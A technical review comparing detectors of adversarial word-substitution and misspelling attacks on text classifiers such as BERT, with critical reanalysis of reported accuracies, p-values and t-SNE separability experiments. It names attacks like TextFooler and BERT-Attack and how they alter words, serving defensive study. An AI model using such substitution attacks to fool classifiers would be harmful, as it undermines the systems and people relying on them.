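In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) assume that an attacker's substitutions depend on one another, so changing some of them at random breaks the combination. Their method, randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), makes no assumption about word frequency. In their tests on news texts attacked by TextFooler, hiding 40% of the words restored the correct label of about half the attacked texts, while accuracy on normal texts stayed above 90%. Substituting random synonyms worked better than hiding words because synonyms preserve more of the meaning.

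The detector works as follows:

1. Exclude the most common words in the training data, such as "a" and "the".
2. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms. The number replaced equals 60% of the text's length, or 80% for long reviews.
3. Repeat this until there are 25 variants, and run each through the target model.
4. Add up the scores z_c that each class receives before the softmax. Flag the input if the class with the highest total differs from the original prediction.

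Three invented variants of the example show how the vote works.

| Variant | Score for negative | Score for positive |
|---|---|---|
| a cheeky fragrant and merry romantic drama | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| a impertinent scented and frisky amorous farce | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| a saucy odoriferous and merry amorous farce | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Total | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The total is higher for "positive", so RS&V flags the sentence, even though one variant is still classified as negative. Because RS&V adds scores instead of counting labels, a variant with a clear result has more influence than a borderline one. The variants don't have to make much sense. In one of Wang and colleagues' news texts, RS&V replaced "puts users at risk" with "blue users at risk", yet the combined vote gave the correct topic with 93.6% confidence.

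Wang and colleagues compared the three detectors on five word-substitution attacks. The table gives the average F1 with BERT as the target model.

| Texts | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.789 | 0.871 | 0.921 |
| IMDB | 0.796 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics) | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.930 |

They also report that RS&V barely changes accuracy on normal texts, but this can hide false alarms. With RoBERTa on Yahoo! Answers, accuracy on normal texts rose from 74.7% to 76.0% when the vote replaced the original prediction, so the vote corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Each correction helps classification but is a false alarm for detection, because nobody had attacked the text.

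RS&V also remained effective when the attack could query the detector while searching for substitutions. Against the genetic attack on a small news classifier, accuracy was 43.6% without a defence, 48.3% with FGWS and 83.3% with RS&V. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random substitutions make it hard to determine which of the attack's changes help.

### The Shapley-value detector

Edoardo Mosca and co-workers (2022) adapted an image detector that examines how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. It measures contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when words are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order. For a text with a set N of n words,

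φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are visible.

Suppose that only the two substitutes in the example can be hidden, and that the probability of "negative" is 0.02 with both hidden, 0.20 with only "impertinent" visible, 0.10 with only "odoriferous" visible, and 0.56 with both visible. Revealing "impertinent" first adds 0.18, and revealing it second adds 0.46, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.32. The value for "odoriferous" is the average of 0.08 and 0.36, or 0.22. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.54. Most of that rise appears only when both words are visible, which is the kind of interaction that RS&V is meant to break.

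The detector passes these values to a classifier trained on normal and attacked texts. This works only if word attacks leave a recognisable pattern of contributions. Tonni and Dras tried four classifiers. On word-altered reviews, a random forest reached 76.4% accuracy and logistic regression 60.5%, so a simple weighted sum of the values seems not to capture the pattern well.

The method fits neither family well. Like a search-based detector, it needs the model's output with different words present, but it relies on the pattern of contributions rather than on whether an edit changes the answer. It also does not use the text's position among other texts.

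### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

In August 2025, Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, combined word masking with a measurement in representation space. They expected the learned representation of an adversarial text to be unstable, so that hiding an important word would move it further than in a normal text. GPS has four steps:

1. Run the text through the target model and average the last layer's vectors to obtain a representation e.
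2. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their word vectors, using the predicted label.
3. Hide each of the 20 highest-ranked words in turn and compute the new representation e_k. The word's sensitivity is s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k), which is 0 if the representation keeps its direction.
4. Give the importance and sensitivity of these words, in their original order, to a small BiLSTM trained on normal and attacked texts.

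For the example sentence, GPS would hide "impertinent", measure the movement, put the word back and move on to the next one. It never checks whether the label changes.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a related language model) as targets. The average sensitivity was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for normal ones. Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio (1.88) as hiding important ones (1.93). The instability therefore seems to affect the whole text, not only the words the attacker changed.

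The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three datasets and both models. TextShield uses several gradient-based word scores, and the sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss can rise near the input.

| Attack | GPS | GPS with random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (words proposed by BERT) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 89.4 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
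| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 92.9 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

GPS has the best average against two of the three attacks. Tuck and Verma describe its accuracy as over 85%, which is true on average but not in five of the six BERT-Attack tests, where it fell as low as 75.5%.

They think gradient ranking does better because it puts altered words near the top. The BERT-Attack results support this, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between ranking quality and detection accuracy. For DeepWordBug there was no significant correlation, yet gradient ranking still beat choosing words at random by more than nine points.

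The target model's confidence may explain part of that gain. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. This factor is 0.437 for the attacked sentence and 0.001 for the original. The importance scores therefore give the BiLSTM indirect information about the model's confidence, and low confidence alone is enough to detect many text attacks. The random version lacks this information because it gives every selected word an importance of 1. Scaling the gradients within each text to the same total would remove most of this information and show how much the sensitivities contribute.

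GPS also worked on some attacks absent from its training data. It reached an F1 of 0.915 on DeepWordBug when trained on TextFooler, but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack when trained on DeepWordBug. Flagging every text in a balanced test set would give about the same F1 as the BERT-Attack result.

GPS's main results include no direct comparison with a density or Mahalanobis detector. Tuck and Verma compared GPS with TextShield and the sharpness detector because earlier work had found these two better than several older methods, including Mahalanobis distance, DISP and FGWS. This is weak evidence that GPS beats the older methods, because the earlier tests used different conditions and Tuck and Verma had to write their own version of TextShield.

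### RTD-Guard

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, published in March 2026, use a language model that has already learned to spot replaced words. Its developers trained this model, ELECTRA, alongside a second network that hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. ELECTRA has to decide for each token whether it is original or a replacement. Zhu and colleagues observe that a word attack produces the same kind of text, so they use ELECTRA without further training:

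1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The target model classifies the text before and after. If c is the label it predicted at first, the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)², where x^m is the text with the hidden tokens.
4. RTD-Guard flags the text if S exceeds 0.09, equivalent to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

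Suppose ELECTRA picks out "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in the example, and hiding them lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.563 to 0.05. The score is then 0.513² = 0.263, well above the threshold. But the standard setting of RTD-Guard would hide five tokens, which could remove much of the meaning of a very short sentence. Zhu and colleagues tested it on longer texts, with median lengths of 44 to 161.

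Choosing tokens by gradient can cause false alarms. In a normal review, the words with the largest gradients are often those that express the opinion, so hiding several of them can change the prediction. ELECTRA avoids this problem because it tends to pick names, rare words and connecting words instead. On AG News, hiding the chosen tokens, deleting them or filling the gaps with likely words gave similar results.

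RTD-Guard's tests include a comparison with RDE, the density estimator by Yoo and colleagues, on a benchmark they also built. Each cell gives RTD-Guard's AUC first, then RDE's. The target model is BERT.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.984 / 0.971 | 0.983 / 0.966 | 0.985 / 0.963 |
| PWWS | 0.983 / 0.956 | 0.980 / 0.945 | 0.986 / 0.944 |
| BAE | 0.978 / 0.953 | 0.981 / 0.956 | 0.983 / 0.953 |
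| TextFooler with stricter limits | 0.975 / 0.954 | 0.965 / 0.980 | 0.989 / 0.949 |

RTD-Guard does better in 11 of the 12 cases. The difference is larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a 10% rate on Yelp, it catches 97.6% of PWWS attacks, while RDE catches 83.8%. The plain Gaussian score again does badly on Yelp, this time against all four attacks. FGWS is also weak against BAE, with an AUC of about 0.71 on all three datasets, perhaps because BAE uses a language model to propose words and doesn't have to choose rare ones.

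The comparison lacks a detector that uses only the target model's confidence. Yin and colleagues' results for such a detector suggest that RTD-Guard outperforms it slightly on AG News and by more on Yelp, although the texts differed. It would also be useful to test RTD-Guard on attacks that continue past the decision boundary, since hiding five tokens may not undo a confident wrong prediction.

Zhu and colleagues tested only word attacks, arguing that spelling checkers can filter out many misspellings. RTD-Guard also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the input.

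### Access and running cost

The detectors differ in what they need from the target model and in how many times they must call it. The table counts one call for the original text and one for each edited version.

| Detector | Attacks addressed | Access to the target model | Use of attacked texts | Calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | Misspellings and replaced words | Labels | Training | 2 |
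| FGWS | Replaced words | Probabilities and training-word counts | Choosing the frequency threshold | 2 |
| RS&V | Replaced words | Class scores and training-word counts | None for training | 26 |
| Shapley values | Replaced words | Outputs | Training | Up to 2ⁿ for n words |
| GPS | Misspellings and replaced words | Representations and gradients | Training | 21, plus one gradient calculation |
| RTD-Guard | Replaced words | Probabilities | None for training | 2 |

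Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word text would take more than a million calls, so programs estimate them from a sample of word sets or use faster approximations that use the network's internals. RS&V and GPS can run with fewer calls than the table shows. Wang and colleagues found that RS&V's accuracy was stable with about ten or more variants, and GPS kept over 98% of its performance when it hid five words instead of 50.

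Running time depends on more than the number of calls to the target model, because some detectors do most of their computation outside it. Zhu and colleagues timed several methods on 2,444 news texts. RTD-Guard and FGWS both call the target model twice, but RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, including its pass through ELECTRA, while FGWS took 78.3 seconds. RDE took 63.9 seconds, so measuring a text's position in representation space was not always faster than editing the text. WDR, another detector from Mosca and co-workers, deletes each word in turn and took 384.1 seconds.

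## How the detectors compare on the same texts

Tonni and Dras compared eight detectors on attacked film reviews (IMDB) and inference pairs (MultiNLI). They ran seven themselves and took the results for the eighth, DISP, from Liu and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50. FGWS and RS&V have no results for the character attack because they only deal with replaced words.

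| Detector | Family | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | Search-based | 89.36 | 77.14 | 74.96 | 61.37 |
| FGWS | Search-based | – | 75.46 | – | 61.12 |
| RS&V | Search-based | – | 88.76 | – | 60.54 |
| Shapley values | Neither | 81.20 | 76.40 | 61.40 | 69.70 |
| LID | Representation-space | 81.40 | 67.50 | 70.35 | 58.38 |
| MDRE | Representation-space | 84.60 | 70.25 | 68.70 | 62.31 |
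| Mahalanobis distance | Representation-space | 91.67 | 81.47 | 69.72 | 62.11 |
| NNIF | Representation-space | 100.00 | 89.90 | 74.50 | 73.51 |

NNIF has the highest accuracy in three columns and is half a point behind DISP in the fourth. Every detector does worse on inference pairs than on reviews under the same attack.

### One altered pair

Tonni and Dras also describe how five of the detectors handled one inference pair. The premise mentions a program that can keep about 100 unfamiliar words in a temporary memory buffer, and the hypothesis is that one can store words in a temporary dictionary. The word attack replaced "store" with "shopping", which changed the prediction from entailment to neutral.

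FGWS missed the attack. It replaced "mentioning" with "name" and "buffer" with "pilot" but left "shopping" in place, presumably because it is a common word. DISP changed "shopping" to "do", which was enough to count as a detection, although it also damaged the premise. NNIF, LID and MDRE detected the attack without having to identify the replaced word. The example shows a weakness of FGWS but can't be used to rank the other four detectors. Tonni and Dras chose it because DISP had handled it correctly.

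### Which leads could be luck

A detector can come out ahead because the test set happens to suit it. If two detectors have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n texts each, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

The true difference should lie within about two standard errors of the measured difference in 95% of such experiments. The next table compares NNIF with its closest rival in each column, assuming 2,000 test texts, or 1,296 for word-altered inference pairs.

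| Task and attack | Closest rival | NNIF's lead in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | Mahalanobis distance | 8.3 | 7.1 to 9.5 |
| IMDB, word | RS&V | 1.1 | −0.8 to 3.1 |
| MultiNLI, character | DISP | −0.5 | −3.2 to 2.2 |
| MultiNLI, word | Shapley values | 3.8 | 0.3 to 7.3 |

Only the lead on misspelt reviews is well beyond chance. Out of 2,000 reviews, NNIF would have made 202 errors and RS&V 225, a lead of 23 reviews. If both detectors judged the same reviews, their errors may overlap, and a small difference means more when they do. But this difference would be statistically significant only if RS&V also made at least 145 of NNIF's errors, which is unlikely for two methods that work so differently.

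The range for NNIF's lead on word-altered inference pairs only just excludes zero. Even if NNIF were no better than its rivals, four independent comparisons would produce at least one range that excludes zero about one time in five. The result favours NNIF, but the lead could easily be much smaller in a second experiment.

These ranges account only for the choice of test texts. Tonni and Dras report a single run of each detector, so it is unknown how much the results would change with a different data split, a different sample of 6,000 training examples or a newly trained target model. The choice of texts alone can change results greatly, as the wide variation in Colombo and colleagues' false-alarm rates showed.

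### Differences in the test data

Tonni and Dras do not seem to have tested all the detectors on the same number of texts. In a test on 2,000 texts, each text counts for 0.05 percentage points, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.05. The published accuracies on reviews are multiples of 0.05 for NNIF, LID, MDRE and the Shapley detector, but not for RS&V (88.76), FGWS (75.46) or Mahalanobis distance (91.67 and 81.47). RS&V and FGWS don't train a classifier on attacked texts, so Tonni and Dras may have tested them on all 10,000. If so, the range for NNIF's lead over RS&V would narrow to between −0.3 and 2.6 points, which still includes zero.

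DISP's figures come from a different sample, because Liu and colleagues used every adversarial example they had. Tonni and Dras point out that this gave DISP the advantage of more training data. The advantage may be small, since DISP learns from misspellings and replacements it generates itself, not from the attacks in the test.

The rule for counting DISP's successes probably understated its accuracy on MultiNLI. It required the repair to restore the original label, whereas a deployed detector would flag any change of label. Flagging any change would catch at least as many attacks and give the same results on normal texts. DISP's accuracy in use would therefore be at least 74.96% on misspelt inference pairs, and NNIF, a narrow second there, might trail by more.

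### Less training data for the older detectors

LID and MDRE scored lower in Tonni and Dras's 2023 tests than in the original 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues. Tonni and Dras attribute MDRE's decline to their smaller training set, which they had to use for every detector because NNIF requires so much computation. Each cell in the next table gives the 2022 value first.

| | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word |
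|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 19,678 → 8,000 | 15,403 → 8,000 | 11,245 → 8,000 | 5,184 → 5,184 |
| LID | 91.42 → 81.40 | 84.06 → 67.50 | 73.28 → 70.35 | 58.49 → 58.38 |
| MDRE | 91.93 → 84.60 | 75.62 → 70.25 | 70.16 → 68.70 | 63.19 → 62.31 |
| FGWS | – | 79.58 → 75.46 | – | 61.28 → 61.12 |

Both experiments used the same amount of data for the last column, because only 3,240 word-altered inference pairs were available. The scores in that column hardly changed, as we would expect if Tonni and Dras's explanation is right.

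Halving the training set is a less convincing explanation for the size of the losses on reviews. LID's logistic regression has 13 parameters, and 8,000 texts should be plenty to fit them, yet LID lost almost 17 points on word-altered reviews. FGWS lost four points on the same reviews, although it uses attacked texts only to choose a threshold. Something else about the sample or the settings probably also changed.

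If the 2022 figures were included, NNIF would still rank first in every column where it leads, but Mahalanobis distance would compare less well. Tonni and Dras describe Mahalanobis distance as better than the baseline detectors or similar to them, but in every column either LID or MDRE scored higher in 2022 than it did in 2023. Mahalanobis distance might also have improved with more data, so the two experiments together don't establish how these three detectors rank.

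### Unequal choices of classifier

Most of the trained detectors pass their measurements to a logistic regression. For Shapley values, Tonni and Dras reported the best of four classifiers for each task and attack. The choice had a large effect on word-altered inference pairs:

| Classifier given the Shapley values | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.8% |
| Neural network | 62.1% |
| Support vector classifier | 63.3% |
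| Random forest | 69.7% |

The best and worst classifiers differ by 17 points, more than the 15 points between the best and worst detectors in that column. If Tonni and Dras chose the best classifier by its test accuracy, the 69.7% is slightly too high, and NNIF's true lead over the Shapley detector is slightly larger than it appears. But a random forest might also have improved LID, MDRE or Mahalanobis distance, whose measurements may not separate the two groups along a straight line. RS&V might have done better too, since Tonni and Dras kept its settings similar to the original ones and note that different settings might suit MultiNLI better.

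### The perfect score on misspelt reviews

NNIF made no errors on misspelt reviews, while no other detector exceeded 92%. Heavy editing may partly explain this. Tonni and Dras write that the character attack may alter at most half the words of a text, but their cap allows almost one edit per word in an average review and nearly four per word in an average inference pair. Most texts probably receive fewer edits, because the attack stops once the label changes.

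Readers would notice many of these edits. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) later studied how suspicious altered texts seem to people, separately from whether the changes are imperceptible. A simple program that counts words missing from a dictionary might also detect the edits, but the 2023 comparison doesn't include one, so it doesn't show how much NNIF adds to a spelling checker.

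The only baseline of this general kind was a language model that Liu and colleagues used to score how natural each text was. Its accuracy was between 47% and 50%, no better than chance, so Tonni and Dras left it out. However, the score multiplied the probabilities of all the words, so a long ordinary review looked less natural than a short misspelt one. Averaging the log probabilities over the words would have removed most of this effect.

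Another missing control is a detector that uses only the predicted label. In a two-class task, every successful attack swaps the label. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacked reviews were originally positive. Flagging every review the model classifies as negative would then catch 70 of the 100 altered reviews and clear 70 of the 100 originals, for an accuracy of 70%. IMDB stores positive and negative reviews in separate folders, so a sample taken in file order could be even more lopsided. The published tables give the number of attacked reviews but not how many were originally positive. Nothing in them suggests a lopsided sample, but the class balance would be worth checking before relying on the perfect score.

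### When attacks are rare

Attacks would usually be much rarer in use than in the balanced test sets, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms. Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, s the share of adversarial inputs that the detector catches and f the share of normal inputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (s = 0.9 and f = 0.1) and one input in 100 is adversarial, only 8.3% of the inputs it flags are adversarial. The table shows how this share changes with the frequency of attacks, for two false-alarm rates.

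| Adversarial inputs | Real alarms, 10% of normal inputs flagged | Real alarms, 1% of normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Accuracy also doesn't show how many of a detector's errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. NNIF's 89.9% on word-altered reviews could come from catching 99.8% of attacks and clearing 80% of normal reviews, or from catching 80% of attacks and clearing 99.8% of normal reviews. If one review in 100 is adversarial, about 5% of alarms are real in the first case and about 80% in the second. Someone deciding whether to deploy the detector would need to know which case applies, but the main comparison gives only accuracy.

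On inference pairs with altered words, the most accurate detector is right 73.5% of the time. If it errs equally often on adversarial and unaltered pairs, and one pair in 100 is adversarial, fewer than 3% of the pairs it flags would be adversarial.

The perfect score doesn't rule out false alarms. A detector that flags none of 1,000 normal texts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if the detector caught every attack, 77% of its alarms would be real if one input in 100 were adversarial, but only 25% if one in 1,000 were. The false-alarm rate in use could also be higher, because the test left out normal reviews that the target model misclassifies.

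### The two families

The comparison does not show that representation-space detectors are generally better than search-based ones. On word-altered reviews, the search-based detectors (DISP, FGWS and RS&V) average 80.5%, and the representation-space detectors (LID, MDRE and Mahalanobis distance) average 73.1%. On word-altered inference pairs, both groups average about 61%. Using the 2022 figures for LID, MDRE and FGWS changes the review averages to 81.8% for search-based detectors and 80.4% for representation-space ones, so most of the gap on reviews depends on which experiment the figures come from.

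NNIF's results differ from those of both groups, particularly on inference pairs with replaced words. Whether its lead comes from the influence scores or from the large number of features it gives its classifier cannot be determined from the table. The results do show that a detector can identify both misspellings and replaced words without editing the text, with accuracy close to or above that of the best search-based method in each column.

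Tonni and Dras trained all the representation-space detectors on thousands of texts altered by the same attack they used in the test. RS&V needed no such training and still came within about a point of NNIF on word-altered reviews. It also needs only 26 runs of the target model per text, whereas NNIF needs 6,000 influence scores. On these results, there is little reason to choose NNIF for screening film reviews for replaced words.

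### Later benchmarks without NNIF

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2023 results, and the main later comparisons of text detectors do not include NNIF. NLPExplorer, an index of computational-linguistics papers, lists no citations of Tonni and Dras, though it may be out of date.

Tuck and Verma did not include NNIF in their tests of GPS. On IMDB reviews with RoBERTa as the target model, GPS reached 91.9% accuracy against TextFooler's word replacements and 95.8% against DeepWordBug's misspellings. These figures look similar to NNIF's, but they come from different attacks and a different target model, so they don't show which detector is better.

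Zhu and colleagues do not mention NNIF in their 2026 survey of earlier detectors. They group detectors by three requirements that make deployment hard: examples of attacks to train on, access to the target model's internals, and many queries. NNIF needs the first two and also the target model's training data, which a company that only rents access to a model would not have.

Tonni and Dras published their code, so other researchers could repeat the experiment. NNIF's long computing time is a likely reason to leave it out of a benchmark. A benchmark like Tuck and Verma's, with three datasets, three attacks and two target models, needs 18 collections of attacked texts. If each collection has 6,000 texts, as in their experiments, and scoring 10,000 texts takes about six weeks, NNIF would take well over a year on one graphics card.

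## What sentiment and inference tasks show about adversarial subspaces

Detection was less accurate on inference pairs than on film reviews, perhaps because adversarial texts occupy different kinds of regions in the two tasks. Tonni and Dras compared these regions by examining the training examples selected for each text by influence scores and nearest-neighbour searches.

### The separability experiment

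They first plotted a film review and its word-altered version, with 25 nearest neighbours and 25 helpful training examples for each. The helpful examples for the two versions formed fairly distinct groups, while the neighbours were mixed. In similar plots for MultiNLI, the helpful examples were less clearly apart. To find out whether this held more widely, they ran the following test on 1,000 pairs of normal and adversarial texts for each combination of task and attack:

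1. For both texts in a pair, list the 100 most influential training examples.
2. Reduce the learned representations of these examples to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data.
3. Train a support vector classifier, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, to tell from a point's position whether it belongs to the normal or the adversarial text's list.
4. Repeat the test with the 100 nearest neighbours of each text.

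An accuracy near 1 means that the two lists occupy separate parts of the plot.

| Task and attack | Influential examples | Nearest neighbours | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | 0.6875 | 0.5626 | < .00001 |
| IMDB, word | 0.7812 | 0.5644 | < .00001 |
| MultiNLI, character | 0.6399 | 0.5625 | < .00001 |
| MultiNLI, word | 0.5603 | 0.5632 | .448 |

Tonni and Dras conclude that influence contributes especially strongly to NNIF on text, except on word-altered inference pairs. On those pairs, neither influence nor nearest neighbours separates adversarial examples better than the other, so they argue that NNIF depends on combining the two. They see this as agreeing with Han and colleagues, who found that influence and word saliency diverge in inference. They also suggest that influence may be this important only for text, but say that this needs more investigation.

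### A different comparison from the image study

Cohen and colleagues found that a normal image's list of helpful examples overlaps with its list of nearest neighbours. The text experiment instead compares a normal text's list with an adversarial text's list, so it cannot confirm or contradict the image finding.

A direct test would count how many of a text's 100 most helpful training examples are also among its 100 nearest neighbours. In a sample of 6,000 training examples, two unrelated lists would share about 1.7 examples on average (100 × 100 / 6,000). If the count were much higher for normal texts than for adversarial ones, that would reproduce the image result. Tonni and Dras do not report this count.

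The plots in the two papers are not directly comparable either. Cohen and colleagues fitted principal component analysis to the whole training set. This projection keeps the directions of greatest variance and never shows two points further apart than they are, whereas a t-SNE plot can.

### Recomputing the p-values

The reported test asks whether the classifier is more accurate with influential examples than with neighbours. With n = 1,000 for each, the test statistic is

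z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p₁ is the accuracy with influential examples, p₂ the accuracy with neighbours and p̄ their average. For word-altered inference pairs, z = −0.0029 / 0.0222 = −0.13. The probability of a value at least this high is .552. The reported .448 is the probability of a value at least this low, which tests the opposite hypothesis. Neither value is significant, so the conclusion stands.

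The p-value for misspelt inference pairs also seems to be wrong. The z of 3.53 gives a p-value of about .0002, rather than less than .00001. That is still strong evidence of a difference.

A test of proportions is a poor fit for these data because it treats each accuracy as a count of successes in 1,000 trials. Each is actually an average of 1,000 separate accuracies, and both averages come from the same pairs of texts. A paired test would probably be much more sensitive. If the difference between the two accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, the standard error would be about 0.003 instead of 0.022. The three large differences would then be even clearer, while −0.0029 would still be within one standard error of zero.

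### What accuracy would chance produce?

The nearest-neighbour accuracies are almost identical in all four rows, between 0.5625 and 0.5644. Two tasks and two quite different attacks are unlikely to produce the same weak signal, so these figures may be what the procedure gives when there is no signal.

The chance level can exceed 0.5 because Tonni and Dras searched for the best classifier settings separately for each plot. They tried every combination of four kernels (which determine the shape of the boundary), five values of one parameter and four of another, 80 in total. Their results table describes the separation as linear, but three of the kernels allow curved boundaries. If the accuracy they report is the same one they used to choose the settings, it is biased upward.

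For 200 points, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 0.035. The best of ten independent attempts would average about 0.55, and the best of 20 about 0.57. The 80 combinations are not independent, since one of the parameters has no effect on the linear kernel, but they could easily behave like ten or 20 independent attempts. Chance could then explain an accuracy of 0.56. Repeating the search with randomly shuffled labels would give an estimate of the chance level.

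Training examples that appear on both lists also limit the accuracy. Each appears twice, in almost the same place but with opposite labels, so a classifier that uses only position can get just one of the two right. If a share s of each list is common to both, the highest possible accuracy is about 1 − s/2, which would be 0.565 with 87 of 100 neighbours in common. The neighbour results could therefore mean that an attack hardly changes a text's neighbourhood, or that it changes the neighbours but leaves the two groups mixed together. Counting the shared neighbours would show which is true without a plot.

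### How t-SNE changes the picture

For each point x_i, t-SNE first converts distances into affinities:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over all other points and σ_i sets how far the neighbourhood of x_i extends. It then arranges the points in the plane so that affinities computed from their new positions match the original ones as closely as possible.

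Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. Very different data can therefore produce the same plot. For example, if all distances within two groups are 1 and all distances between them are 2, adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are then barely distinguishable by distance, but t-SNE can draw them exactly as before.

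Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that the strength of clusters in the data cannot be inferred from a t-SNE plot. They also prove that nearly identical data sets can give completely different plots. In one of their experiments, adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. Tonni and Dras include the two texts themselves in their example plots. If they also included them in the 1,000 projections, a text surrounded by its own neighbours could have a similar effect.

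Their plot of the film review seems to distort distances. They describe many of the adversarial review's nearest neighbours as lying near the normal review, and its helpful examples as lying near the adversarial review itself. But no other training example can be closer to a text than its nearest neighbours. If both sets come from the same layer, the plot shows some of these points in the wrong order of distance from the adversarial review.

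A consistent accuracy of 0.78 over 1,000 pairs must still reflect some real difference between the lists, because the t-SNE algorithm has no information about which list a point belongs to. But the accuracy does not measure how large the difference is, and the lists could differ even if accuracy were near chance. Training the classifier on the full representations would avoid the problem, if its accuracy were measured on points held out of training. Held-out points are necessary because a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 points in 768 dimensions perfectly, even if their labels are random.

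### A changed label can separate the lists by itself

A successful attack changes the predicted label, which in a two-class model swaps the helpful and harmful training examples. If an attack changes a review's predicted label from positive to negative, the helpful examples are probably mostly positive reviews for the original and mostly negative ones for the altered version. The target model has learned a boundary between these classes, so the two sets of helpful examples should lie in different regions.

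The same should happen with two unaltered reviews, one positive and one negative, so such pairs would be a useful control. If their helpful examples separated as well as those of attacked pairs, the experiment would be detecting the change of label rather than anything specific to adversarial text.

The separation should be weaker with three classes. If an attack changes "entailment" to "neutral", a training pair labelled "contradiction" might help either prediction by making the other less likely, so it could appear on both lists. The lower accuracies on MultiNLI might therefore come partly from the number of classes rather than the nature of inference.

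The experiment also gives the classifier information that a detector lacks, because a detector never sees a text's original. Suppose that half the attacks turn positive reviews negative and the other half do the reverse. The two lists could be perfectly separable within every pair, but half of the normal texts and half of the adversarial texts would have mostly positive helpful examples. A detector that knew only where a text's list was located would then do no better than guessing. Conversely, if an attack moves a text away from the training data without changing its list, the separability is at chance, but a detector could use the greater distances.

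Tonni and Dras's own results show that separability is a poor guide to detection accuracy. On reviews, the influential examples separate better under the word attack than under the character attack, but NNIF detects the character attack more accurately. On inference pairs, switching from the character to the word attack lowers separability from 0.64 to the level of the neighbour results, but lowers NNIF's accuracy by only one percentage point.

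This weakens the claim that NNIF needs to combine influence and nearness to detect word-altered inference pairs. NNIF also uses harmful examples and many examples beyond the top 100, and either could supply the missing signal. A better test would remove parts of the detector, as Cohen and colleagues did for images, and compare NNIF with a version that uses the distances to the same number of nearest neighbours and no influence scores.

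### Other differences between the tasks

IMDB and MultiNLI differ in several ways besides the kind of judgement they require. The table lists the main ones and how each might weaken the inference results.

| | IMDB | MultiNLI | Possible effect on inference results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 3 | Examples of the third class may appear on both lists |
| Average length | 262 words | 34 words | The attack has fewer words to change, so it may leave fewer traces |
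| Target model's accuracy | 92.90% | 82.01% | Classes probably overlap more in representation space |
| Source of test texts | Same as training texts | Different from training texts | Normal texts may already look unusual |
| Training examples sampled for influence | 30% | 1.9% | Most of the strongest influences are missing |

The sampling difference could greatly affect the influence results. The sample would contain only about two of the 100 most influential examples for an inference pair, compared with about 30 for a review. The lists for inference pairs therefore consist mostly of examples with weaker effects.

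Sampling should affect nearest neighbours less. In both tasks, 100 neighbours make up 1.7% of the sample, so the region they cover holds about the same share of the training data. Ma and colleagues note that smaller samples make neighbour-based estimates more variable but can still reveal a large difference.

Differences in text length make it hard even to apply attacks of equal strength. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, let attacks replace 30% of the words in news texts but only 10% in film reviews. TextFooler still reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.3% on the reviews, compared with 27.9% on the news. The lower limit allows more replacements in a long text, about 26 in a 262-word review compared with about 13 in a 44-word news item.

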